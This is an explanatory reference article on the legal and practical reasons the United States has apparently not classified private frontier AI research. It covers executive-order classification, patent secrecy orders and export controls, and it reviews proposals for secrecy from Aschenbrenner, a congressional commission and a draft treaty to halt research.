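# Why the United States has not classified frontier AI research

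## What would it mean to classify AI research?

Frontier AI research is the work that leading AI developers do to build their most capable models, find better ways to train them, and learn what they can do. In the United States, most of this work happens inside private companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which sell access to many of the models and keep others to themselves.

The federal government has long classified some research, meaning that the law restricts access to people whom the government has vetted and who need the information for their work. No public record shows that it has classified a company's frontier AI research, although such a decision can itself be secret. Officials do see the models as a security concern. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump told agencies to protect frontier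 models and their data centres from foreign adversaries and to work more closely with the companies that build the models.

### How classification works

Presidents have set most of the classification rules by executive order since 1940, a history the Congressional Research Service traces in *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023). The current rules are in President Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Agencies were still working under them in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives issued a notice on declassification (ISOO, 2026).

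Under the order, an official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have the authority to classify. The government must own the information, have produced or commissioned it, or control it, which is a demanding requirement when a private company holds the information. The information must fall into one of eight categories, including cryptology, weapons of mass destruction, and "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security". The official must also have reason to expect that unauthorised disclosure would damage national security, and must be able to describe the damage. The level of classification depends on the expected harm, with Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

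Few people hold this authority. The President, the Vice President, agency heads and others whom the President designates have it, and they can delegate it in writing. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) reports 1,661 delegations across 19 agencies. Nobody at an AI company has this authority. A government contractor or grantee who produces something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the agency concerned, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

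Ordinary information is "born in the open", as the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson write in *AI “Born Secret”?*, and stays unclassified until an official classifies it. Under Executive Order 13526, an official in significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, and one in doubt about the level must choose the lower. Officials may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. When they do classify something, they must set an end date, normally within 10 years and at most 25, though a review panel can approve exemptions that keep some older records secret for 50 years or more.

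A person needs three things to read classified information: a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know". A clearance is the government's finding, after an investigation, that it may trust the person with secrets. A need to know is the executive branch's decision that the person requires this particular information for an authorised government task, so a Top Secret clearance does not give access to every Top Secret file. Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, traces the need-to-know rule to weapons research in the Second World War, and notes that it significantly delayed the atomic bomb project at least once. In an AI company, the rule could keep a cleared researcher working on one model from reading another team's results.

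Officials who break these rules can lose their clearances or their jobs. Some violations can also lead to prison, but no single statute makes every unauthorised disclosure a crime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (2017). A federal employee who removes classified material to keep it somewhere unauthorised faces up to five years. The Espionage Act of 1917 sets a maximum of ten years for unlawfully gathering, keeping or passing on information about the national defence, whether or not it is marked classified. Giving such information to a foreign government's agent can bring a life sentence or, in some circumstances, the death penalty.

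The government can already impose secrecy in three ways. Officials can classify information under the executive order. The Atomic Energy Act makes information on nuclear weapons and nuclear materials "Restricted Data", which is "born secret", meaning that it is classified from the moment anyone creates it, without a decision by an official. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government declare a patent application secret if disclosing the invention might harm the country (Congressional Research Service, 2006).

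### Weights, methods and findings

A government that wanted to classify frontier AI research would have to decide which part of it to make secret. One option is the model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. They are stored in very large files, and anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model without knowing how its makers built it. Keeping weights secret mostly means guarding the machines that hold them. But companies earn money from weights by running them on servers for the public, and only cleared people on approved systems may handle classified material. A company whose weights became classified would probably have to stop selling the model to the public.

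It is also unclear how much of a model would be secret. Zhang and Henderson consider a model that has absorbed nuclear weapons information. They suggest that the weights themselves might be born secret if anyone can download them, but that perhaps only the outputs would be born secret if the company can filter them.

Training methods are knowledge, which makes them harder to keep secret than model weights. A method can fit in a short paper or in one researcher's memory. A researcher who changes jobs takes it along, and another laboratory may discover it independently. Forbidding publication also means forbidding speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech probably protects algorithms but not weights. They expect courts to treat the classification of research as a prior restraint, a government order that forbids speech before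 it takes place.

Sensitive methods are also hard to separate from general science. Congress faced this problem in 1945, when the first draft of the Atomic Energy Act left "basic scientific information" free and restricted "related technical information". According to Quist, the two proved hard to distinguish, and the final act tightly controlled all atomic energy information. A paper on why some neural networks learn faster than others could fall into either category.

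Findings about capabilities can be shorter still. People who hear that a model has broken a certain cipher know that the attempt is worth making, even if they don't learn how it was done. But the cipher's users need the same news so that they can replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI faced this choice in December 2026. In a joint statement, they disclosed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They urged everyone to move to newer standards but did not name any algorithm.

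Secrecy about findings also makes it harder for outsiders to judge the testing. Semafor reported that the White House had discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic a framework for evaluating the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. Companies would be asked to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, and the White House did not plan to publish the details, according to the report. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected in *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that the public cannot examine the quality or relevance of the benchmarks. Part of the government's testing is already classified. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 lets companies voluntarily give the government early access to certain models, and *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that a classified threshold determines which ones.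 Passing the threshold does not make a model itself classified.

### Secrecy without classification

AI companies keep much of their work secret without being ordered to. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* describes an OpenAI model that was good enough to win a gold medal in the leading mathematics competition, and that the company planned to hold back for months. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, says the world's best AI capabilities are confined to undisclosed models that only company staff can use. Such information can be a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it and it has value because rivals lack it. The owner can sue anyone who steals the secret, but is also free to license or publish it. A rival who works out the same thing honestly may use it.

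Export controls are government rules that restrict where technology goes, but they don't classify the information. A company needs a licence before it sends a controlled item or technology abroad or gives it to a foreign national. Showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the United States is a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to that colleague's country. An American colleague can see the same technology without a security clearance. The Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models in June 2026.

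A company that works for a federal agency may also accept limits on disclosure in its contract. Some of these limits apply to Controlled Unclassified Information, which is unclassified material that needs protection under law or policy. This category includes what a company creates or holds on the government's behalf, but does not cover research the company does for itself. Courts can enforce disclosure agreements strictly. In a case cited by the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court awarded the government the profits from a book that a former CIA employee had published without submitting it for review, although the agency had accepted that the book contained nothing classified.

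Researchers and companies can also withhold work by choice, and they can change their minds without breaking any law. In 1940, physicists in the United States held back papers on nuclear fission without a government order, including a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got that measurement wrong and turned to heavy water. In 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, initially 20 and later 150, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that the two companies were also restricting access to cryptographic research.

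### One discovery under each status

Suppose a private laboratory, spending its own money, finds a way to train a model of a given ability for a tenth of the usual cost. The method's legal status would determine what the laboratory could do next.

| Status | Who may read it | May the laboratory publish it? | May it sell the method? | May it patent it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret, or voluntary withholding | Anyone the laboratory chooses | Yes, but publication ends the secret | Yes | Yes, but the patent reveals the method |
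| Export control | Americans; most foreign nationals only under a licence | Generally yes, since the Commerce Department's rules usually exempt published technology | Yes at home; abroad under a licence | Yes |
| Contract terms (if an agency had paid for the work) | People the contract allows | Only as the contract allows | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
| Classification | People with a clearance, a signed agreement and a need to know | No | Only to cleared buyers with a need to know | Not while the method stays classified |
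| Secrecy order | People who already know it, and others the government approves | No | Only with government permission | Not until the order ends |
| A born-secret law for AI (hypothetical) | Cleared people only, from the moment of discovery | No | Only as the law allows | Only as the law allows |

Classification would limit which of a laboratory's own staff could see its research. Security clearances go almost exclusively to American citizens, so a foreign researcher could lose the right to read about a method they had helped invent.

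In this example, though, the government has neither paid for the method nor taken control of it, so the method does not meet the executive order's condition on ownership or control. A secrecy order requires a patent application, and a laboratory can keep the method as a trade secret instead of filing one. The Restricted Data category requires neither government ownership nor a patent application, but it covers only nuclear matters. Congress would have to pass a law to create a comparable category for AI.

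A second laboratory might independently find the same method a month later. Trade secret law would leave it free to use and publish the method, and a secrecy order on the first laboratory's patent application would not automatically bind the second. But a born-secret law would cover both laboratories, and the second might not know that its own discovery was illegal to share.

### Three explanations

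One explanation for why this research remains unclassified is that governments classify what they consider instruments of war or espionage, and American officials see AI mainly as a commercial technology whose growth helps the country. On this account, officials may have the power to impose secrecy but have seen no reason to use it, and the policy would change if they came to see AI as a weapon.

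Another explanation is that legal and practical obstacles make classification difficult, even if officials want it. Existing secrecy law covers government information, nuclear information and patent applications, but much of a company's research falls into none of these categories. Mark and Scher add that, under the Constitution, the government could justify a prior restraint only by proving that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Practical obstacles include a workforce largely without security clearances and foreign laboratories that may find the same methods.

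Another possible explanation is that the government defers to private developers. Officials would recognise the danger and have at least some power to act, but would let the companies decide what to publish, sell or hold back, even where the findings plainly concern national security. Officials would advise the companies and rely on voluntary testing and consultation.

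## What has the government made secret, and what has it left open?

All three explanations assume that frontier AI research is unclassified, and as far as the public can tell, it is. The government has not announced classifying any private laboratory's research, and no secrecy order on a frontier model has come to light. Congress has not created a born-secret category for AI.

Some work involving AI is classified. In the known cases, the government has classified material it owns or produced itself, such as data on nuclear weapons, but not the companies' own research.

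### Commercial models on classified computers

The best-documented case is at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the United States built the first atomic bomb. In early 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on a Los Alamos supercomputer called Venado. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* describes Venado as a resource Los Alamos would share with Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other two nuclear weapons laboratories.

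According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, a company representative arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of OpenAI's o3 model. This account is second-hand, because the Vox reporter visited the laboratory in January 2026. The laboratory's own announcement does not mention the briefcases, but it confirms that o3 was running on Venado, on a classified network, by 28 August 2025 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

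The two accounts differ slightly on when Venado moved to the secure network. Vox says it moved in August, after scientists had used the model for many kinds of research, while the laboratory said only that it moved "earlier this year". The laboratory listed the study of ageing plutonium and of guardrails against biological threats among the machine's new uses. Venado is not connected to the wider internet, and officials would not let the Vox reporter ask the model questions.

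None of this made o3 itself a secret. OpenAI was selling public access to the same model at the time, and the laboratory's announcement mentions no restriction on the company's research. The guards and briefcases don't show that the weights were classified either, because OpenAI had never published them and had commercial reasons to protect them. Outsiders cannot see the work that government scientists do with their copy.

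That copy could itself become secret if the laboratory trained it on nuclear secrets. The United States conducted more than 1,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, and Vox describes their results as training data for AI that helps maintain the arsenal. Such training would not affect the version on OpenAI's servers.

### Nuclear tests of models, and intelligence assessments

The government also tests whether commercial models reveal information about nuclear weapons. Company staff cannot do this alone, because a tester needs to know the right answer to judge how dangerous a model's answer is, and the right answer may be Restricted Data. In an October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, President Joe Biden told the Energy Department to develop classified and unclassified tests of this kind.

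Anthropic said in August 2025 that it had been working on such assessments since April 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons laboratories. Together they had built a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, with 96% accuracy in early tests. The filter drew on knowledge that the government keeps secret, but officials gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that its staff were allowed to see, so the company could use the filter in a commercial product.

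Some testing by the weapons laboratories is not about weapons. Before the Venado agreement, Los Alamos National Laboratory worked with OpenAI to assess the reasoning abilities of an earlier model, o1. The government keeps parts of its cybersecurity testing secret, including the threshold under Executive Order 14409 and the White House's unpublished review framework.

Intelligence assessments are the other classified category. Agencies routinely classify their estimates of a rival's capabilities because these can reveal how the agencies got their information. The press has reported some of their concerns about AI. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that intelligence officials feared China could steal American companies' work on code-breaking and use it to make progress of its own. The companies themselves had told the National Security Agency (NSA), the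 government's code-breaking agency, about that work.

A company's finding can appear in a classified document without becoming classified in the company's own files. For example, an NSA analyst might write a Top Secret memo about a result while the researchers who found it still keep their notes as an ordinary trade secret. If the company says nothing about the result, outsiders cannot tell whether it is classified or a trade secret.

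VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He likens this to a secret regulatory regime, but does not say what legal authority officials used or whether they classified anything. If he is right, the government has been limiting what companies release without telling the public, which is different from classifying the research.

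### Secrecy orders on patents

Patent secrecy orders are the only kind of secrecy for which the government regularly publishes counts that include private inventors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* collects the Patent Office's figures for each fiscal year, which ends on 30 September.

| Fiscal year | Orders in force at year's end | New orders | New orders on private inventors | Private share of new orders |
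|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 | 47% |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 | 48% |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 | 1% |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 | 20% |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 | 0% |

In *Your patent sucks* (2026), patent attorney Steve Hansen gives later figures of 6,543 secrecy orders in force and 18 new ones imposed on private inventors in fiscal 2025. Hansen adds that no client had received one in more than 25 years of practice.

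The term "private inventor" includes companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* explains that the government can impose a secrecy order on an application that a private company owns entirely and developed without federal support. An order on a training method that an AI company had funded itself should therefore appear among the private cases. There were only 94 new private cases across every field of technology in the six years to September 2025, and none in 2024. The sharp rise in new orders in 2024 therefore did not come from a government effort to keep private AI patents secret.

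Most of the rise came from the armed forces. The Navy sponsored 168 of the 356 new orders in 2024 and the Air Force 113. The NSA sponsored two, its first in the five years.

It is unclear how the Patent Office would count an order on a company that also works for the government. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) describes private inventors as people who are not government employees or contractors, but its account of the previous year's figures refers to inventions in which the government has no property interest. OpenAI has government contracts, so an order on its privately funded work would count as private under the second description but perhaps not under the first.

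The published figures divide new orders by sponsoring agency and by type, but they do not identify the inventions or mention AI. In 2024, 145 of the new orders were of the type linked to export control, and 94 were of a type for classified material, up from 8 the year before. Some of those 94 applications could describe military uses of AI, but there is no way to tell from the figures.

The Patent Office screens applications against a list of sensitive subjects to decide which ones to review. The current list is classified, according to *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026). The most recent version that outsiders can read dates from 1971 and includes chemical warfare agents, but also solar generators and inflatable boats. The government released the 2009 version almost entirely blacked out. Since the 1971 list was so broad, machine learning may well be on the current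 one, but being listed only leads to a review.

The counts also stop in September 2025, before much of the government activity described in this reference, and they miss any invention that a company never tries to patent. Lily Iacurci of IFI Claims, a patent data company, told IPWatchdog (*Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time*, 2026) that some companies build large AI patent portfolios while others rely more on trade secrets. Laboratories probably keep their most valuable training methods as trade secrets.

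### Could there be secrecy that nobody has noticed?

A single secrecy order on an AI invention could easily go unnoticed. The order binds everyone who knows of the invention, and Hansen puts the penalty for disclosing it at a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The Patent Office also does not publish the application, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2025), so outsiders cannot tell that anyone tried to patent the invention.

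Even so, some individual secrecy orders have become public. The Federation of American Scientists' collection includes petitions from inventors who asked the Patent Office to lift their orders, and lists of patents that the office granted after an order ended. It also covers Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, two inventors who sued the Air Force for compensation in 2014 and settled for $63,000 in 2015. But such records can take years to appear, so an order from 2025 or 2026 might not have produced any yet.

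Recent events give a rough idea of how long a larger secret can last. VandeHei writes that the administration and the leading laboratories had been discussing AI and encryption privately since the summer of 2026. The NSA asked the companies to pause their code-breaking research, and Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. News of the pauses began to appear at the end of November. At least three companies and two government bodies had kept the discussions secret for several months, but less than a year.

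That example also shows that a few months of silence is weak evidence that nothing is happening. The government could have classified a particular finding in the autumn of 2026 without anyone outside knowing. The President can issue classified directives, so officials would not need to announce it. A company could also put a dozen cleared employees on a secret government project while its other researchers carried on as before.

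A general regime would be much harder to hide. If the government classified the training methods of every leading developer, thousands of employees would need security clearances, and investigators would have to question many of their friends and former colleagues. Most foreign researchers would lose access to their own projects. Companies would have to advertise ordinary research jobs as requiring clearances. A much narrower proposal has already leaked. Two people told Reuters that the NSA was considering clearances for AI researchers who do sensitive work on cryptography, though Reuters had not established whether the agency meant to make them a formal requirement.

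Companies would also have to move the research onto approved computers in approved buildings. When Los Alamos moved its Venado supercomputer to a secure network, a number of scientific projects lost access to it, which is one reason the laboratory planned two new supercomputers. Los Alamos was already a weapons laboratory with cleared staff, so an AI company that trains models in large commercial data centres would face far more disruption, and its suppliers and customers would notice.

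The financial effects would also leave evidence, especially if companies had to stop selling their models. Google's parent company, Alphabet, must tell its shareholders about events that seriously affect its business. Some people who lost money or work would probably sue, and although a judge can seal the evidence, the existence of a lawsuit usually becomes known.

If the government were making AI research secret, the number of published papers and patents would also fall. IFI CLAIMS's *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026) reports that American patents on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, rose 11% in 2025. American AI patents overall were about 7% below their 2023 level, but a few hundred secrecy orders a year across all technologies are unlikely to explain much of that fall. However, the Patent Office often takes two years or more to grant a patent,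 so secrecy that began in 2026 might not affect the number of grants until 2028.

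## Who has proposed making frontier AI research secret, and why?

Several people outside government have proposed making frontier AI research secret, some to keep China from stealing American work and others to stop the research itself. One investor says that Biden administration officials threatened to classify parts of it. A commission that advises Congress has called for a national race to build the most capable AI, comparing the effort to the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the first atomic bomb.

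### Stopping theft

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a detailed case for secrecy in Situational Awareness, a 2024 series of essays on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at any mental task. He wrote that American laboratories guarded their research about as well as an ordinary start-up, and that China could easily steal it. He said that thousands of people had access to the most important methods, that some of them talked about their work at parties, and that the companies hardly checked anyone's background. He wanted the United States to protect this research as carefully as it protects the blueprints of a new bomber.

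Aschenbrenner wanted to secure both model weights and training methods, but thought the methods were more urgent. He argued that a thief would have gained little from the weights of OpenAI's then-current GPT-4, while the methods that laboratories were developing in 2024 would go into every later model. He estimated that better methods cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold each year. At that rate, a two-year lead in methods is equivalent to having roughly ten times a rival's computing power, and a four-year lead roughly a hundred times. By comparison, he guessed that American export controls on chips raised Chinese laboratories' computing costs only about threefold.

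Some of his proposals would not involve the government. He pointed to trading firms that keep their strategies secret, even though an employee could give away a firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation. He thought only dozens of people at an AI laboratory need to know the details of any one breakthrough. A company could vet those people and limit everyone else's access, as any owner of a trade secret is allowed to do.

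He did not think this would be enough against a determined intelligence agency. To stop one, he wanted researchers to hold security clearances, accept constant monitoring and work in the kind of secure room that the government uses for classified material. Data centres would be cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, and the NSA would regularly try to break in to test their security. He wanted the same protection for the computers that run finished models, though it is hard to see how a company could then sell its best model over the internet.

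Aschenbrenner did not say which law would authorise all this. He assumed that the government could supply what companies lack, including the power to vet staff intensively and threaten leakers with prison. He cited an anonymous security expert's estimate that, even after a crash security programme by the companies, China could probably steal the weights of an AGI if it made the theft its top priority. Getting the probability of theft below 10% would take "more or less, a government project". Aschenbrenner did not explain how the expert reached the estimate.

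He also predicted that government officials would eventually find the situation unbearable and demand a security crackdown, even if they waited until companies were about to build AI far more capable than any person. By December 2026 they had not publicly imposed one on the laboratories as a whole. The closest they had come was the NSA's reported idea of requiring clearances for some cryptography researchers.

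Critics of strict security say that it would slow American research. Aschenbrenner replied that a 10% slowdown would hurt a company that accepted it alone, but that the country would gain if every company did, because America would keep 90% of its speed and stop giving away its results. This is an argument for making strict security compulsory, since no company has a good reason to adopt it first. The argument also depends on the slowdown being small, and he offered the 10% figure as an illustration, not a measurement.

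His main historical example is the graphite measurement of 1940. Enrico Fermi made the measurement and reluctantly withheld it after the physicist Leo Szilard pressed him to. The episode shows that keeping one result secret can matter a great deal, even when scientists do it voluntarily.

### Winning a race

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) begins by recommending that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Congress created the commission to advise it on China, but does not have to follow its advice.

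The recommendation has two specific parts. Congress would provide money and authority for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Secretary of Defense would give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the federal system that makes suppliers fill defence orders first. The recommendation does not mention classifying AI research, requiring security clearances or imposing secrecy orders.

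The commission did ask for secrecy elsewhere on the same list. It wanted a classified assessment of whether American intelligence could detect China preparing for war, and a classified report on the Chinese military's command and electronic warfare systems. It also wanted to bar China-based investors from holding board seats or information rights in strategic technology sectors, because both give investors access to sensitive information. This ban would keep some AI research from Chinese investors but not from American investors in the same company.

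Even so, a government programme could make classification easier, because officials have a much stronger claim to classify research that an agency funds under contract than privately funded work. Congress could therefore make secrecy easier by funding the programme, without voting on secrecy itself. But a race would also give officials a reason to use secrecy sparingly, since the need-to-know rule slowed the original Manhattan Project.

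### A reported threat to classify mathematics

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, says that Biden administration officials told him they could make parts of AI mathematics secret. The account became widely known after his December 2024 interview with the journalist Bari Weiss, *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, in The Free Press. He had told the story that July on a podcast in which he and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, explained why they were endorsing Donald Trump.

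Fortune (2024) reported the July version, in which Andreessen said he was quoting the reply he had received "verbatim". He recalled being told that the government had classified entire areas of physics in the nuclear era, that this research had vanished, and that the government could do the same for AI and "classify any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction". In this telling, the purpose was to end the research, whoever was doing it. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wanted American laboratories to continue the research in secret.

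In a December interview, Andreessen also recalled officials saying that AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government". MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site, quoted the remark when the interview drew new attention in early 2026.

The officials Andreessen met have not given their side in public, and their names are not public. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) dates the meetings to May 2024. Horowitz offered some corroboration when he described the conversation to AWG in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026). He said he had told a White House official that restricting AI models meant outlawing mathematics. According to Horowitz, the official answered "Yes, we can do that" and said the government had done it with nuclear physics in the 1940s.

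Horowitz's and Andreessen's accounts both include the nuclear comparison but differ on what it meant. In Horowitz's version, an official is defending the government's power to restrict mathematics during an argument about regulation. In Andreessen's, officials say outright that they will classify whatever they consider dangerous. Horowitz is Andreessen's business partner and opposed the same AI policies, so he is not an independent witness. Someone in the White House probably brought up nuclear secrecy, but there is much less reason to think that the administration planned to copy it.

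Sam Altman and David Sacks also often come up in discussions of the story, but neither can settle whether it is true. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Weiss "I don't think it's true", according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He was responding to the claim that officials wanted to protect a few large companies from competition, and Weiss had not asked him about classification. Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, replied "True" to a clip of Andreessen's remarks in March 2026, but he had not worked for Biden.

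Biden's published policy was milder than the reported threat. His October 2024 memorandum, issued after the meetings, called for classified tests of whether models reveal nuclear secrets. No public record shows an attempt to classify the mathematics behind the models. If the quotations are accurate, at least one official believed the government had the power to classify it, though that official may have been wrong about the law.

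Andreessen objects to secrecy, yet Aschenbrenner quotes him as assuming that China had already penetrated all the laboratories and was downloading their research every night. Both men thought the research was leaking, but they drew opposite conclusions about government control.

### Halting research by treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make a much more detailed proposal to stop research. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI far smarter than people could wipe out humanity. Their draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a worldwide halt until researchers can build such systems safely.

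The treaty would first limit computing power. It would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and inspectors would monitor those above 10²². But training methods keep improving, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation required for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, so inspectors would no longer monitor the run. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could finish it in about a week. The limit would gradually stop working unless governments also restricted research into better training methods.

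Article VIII of the draft restricts research on methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and on ways of training models outside monitored facilities. It also covers better AI chips and better ways of making them. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

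An international office called the Research Controls division would sort restricted research into two groups. Laboratories could continue "controlled" research under monitoring. "Prohibited" research would be illegal for everyone, including governments, and no country that signed could fund, teach or publish it. In the draft, "classifies" refers to this sorting, not to security clearances.

The ban would rest on the treaty and on new national laws to enforce it. Scher and colleagues cite existing American law only as precedent, pointing to deemed exports, patent secrecy orders, and the arms-export rules that held back private work on cryptography until 1996. Their closest precedent is the born-secret rule for nuclear information, because it covers private discoveries too. That rule still allows cleared scientists to design nuclear weapons, but Article VIII would stop prohibited AI research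 even in a government laboratory.

A researcher doing legal work might discover a forbidden method by accident. Article IX would require each country to set up a secure system for reporting and containing such discoveries. Each country would then share the reports with the Research Controls division, where every member country has a representative. An American company's accidental breakthrough could therefore reach a Chinese official.

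Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would give up America's lead in AI and that inspections might expose sensitive information. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", but consider these necessary because the alternative could be human extinction. They think neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

### Checking that nobody is doing the research

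Scher (2026), one of the draft's co-authors, later looked at whether countries could enforce such a ban. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 possible tools without taking a position on which research to forbid. Two resemble existing secrecy law. Inspectors could review papers before publication, and laboratories could guard the methods and data they already have so that other groups cannot continue the work. Scher cites the born-secret rule as a precedent for both.

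Scher writes that guarding existing methods would delay a secret project but could not rule out that someone had started one. The methods are often small pieces of knowledge, and company security would probably fail against a well-equipped state.

Experiments are also hard to detect. Scher cites an analysis that found that about half of the new methods behind two AI models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese-developed DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Eight chips would cost about $250,000 at 2025 prices, and Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. Proving that a method works in a very large model takes more computing power, so a secret project would be easier to spot if it tried to scale up.

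Scher thinks making the research a crime would discourage most people. The paper estimates that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. AI systems may be doing most of the research by the time a treaty takes effect. They are easier to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, although monitoring them would raise fewer legal objections.

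### Secret from whom?

Secrecy means very different rules in these proposals. The table shows how each aim would apply to model weights, training methods and findings about what models can do. The commission's AGI recommendation does not mention secrecy, so the column on winning a race is an inference from the goal of building AGI first. Aschenbrenner did not set out rules for findings, so his entry for them is also an inference.

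| Part of the research | To stop theft | To win a race | To halt dangerous research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Keep them from foreign governments | Keep them from rivals, but let American developers build on them | Allow existing models; ban new ones above the computing limit |
| Training methods | Limit them to the people who need them | Share them among companies in the programme | Ban work on prohibited methods, as well as teaching and publishing them |
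| Findings about capabilities | Hide those that would help a spy choose a target | Share them with officials and participating companies | Show them to inspectors, since an unexplained improvement could reveal illegal research |

Classification fits the first aim best, because it lets authorised people keep working while shutting out foreign governments. It could also slow a race if companies in the same programme could not read each other's results. But a treaty to halt research would need much more openness between governments. One of the main dangers Scher wants inspectors to detect is "a secret Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the best ways to find hidden projects, but a government that classified its laboratories' work could prosecute an employee who told foreign inspectors about it.

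## Does existing law let the government classify a company's AI research?

Existing law gives the government no general power to classify research that a private company pays for and keeps to itself. It does let officials classify AI work done for the government, keep some patent applications secret, and restrict information about how to build a nuclear weapon. All three powers were in force in the summer of 2026.

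The private laboratory in the earlier example used its own money to find a way to train a model for a tenth of the usual cost. If officials learned of the method and wanted to keep it from China, their options would depend mostly on who paid for the work and whether the laboratory had applied for a patent, and much less on how dangerous the method is.

### Information the government owns or controls

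Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued, lets officials classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for the government. This limit is in the order's definition of "information", so the order gives officials no authority to classify purely private research.

"Control" is the vaguest of these terms, and the order does not define it. The federal rules for carrying out the order, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting and Definitions* (current in August 2026), define it as the authority of the agency that originated information, or of its successor, to regulate access to that information. No agency originated the laboratory's training method, so no agency controls it in this sense. The power to regulate the laboratory, or to require a licence before it exports the method, is not control under this definition.

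Giving the government a copy of a model probably wouldn't change this. The company still originated the model, and having a copy doesn't make the weights government information. When officials test a model under Executive Order 14409, an agency can classify the results, because those are the government's own work.

The subject of AI research would rarely prevent the government from classifying it. A cheaper training method could count as a technological matter relating to national security. A finding that a model can break a cipher would fall under cryptology. The order also covers the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems and infrastructure, which would include flaws that a model finds in a power grid's software. Officials can also classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something sensitive. An agency's table of every laboratory's computing power might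 qualify, but a private investor's table of the same facts would not, because the government doesn't own it.

The order's protection for basic science is fairly weak. It covers only basic research, and only when that research has no clear relation to national security. A theory of why neural networks learn would probably be protected. A method for training frontier models at a tenth of the cost is closer to applied research, and officials who feared that China would steal it could easily argue that it affects national security.

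The order also bars officials from classifying information to restrain competition, hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment. If the officials in Andreessen's story had wanted secrecy in order to reserve the AI industry for a few large companies, the order would have forbidden it. But a company cannot enforce the order against the government in court. Someone with authorised access to the information can challenge its classification status inside the agency and then appeal to a panel of officials, but a researcher without a clearance cannot.

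A President could amend the order to remove the ownership condition. Officials could then classify private research, but that alone would not oblige a researcher who had never signed a secrecy agreement to keep it secret. The government would need a statute for that. The Espionage Act is the obvious candidate, but courts have generally applied it to information that the government keeps closely held.

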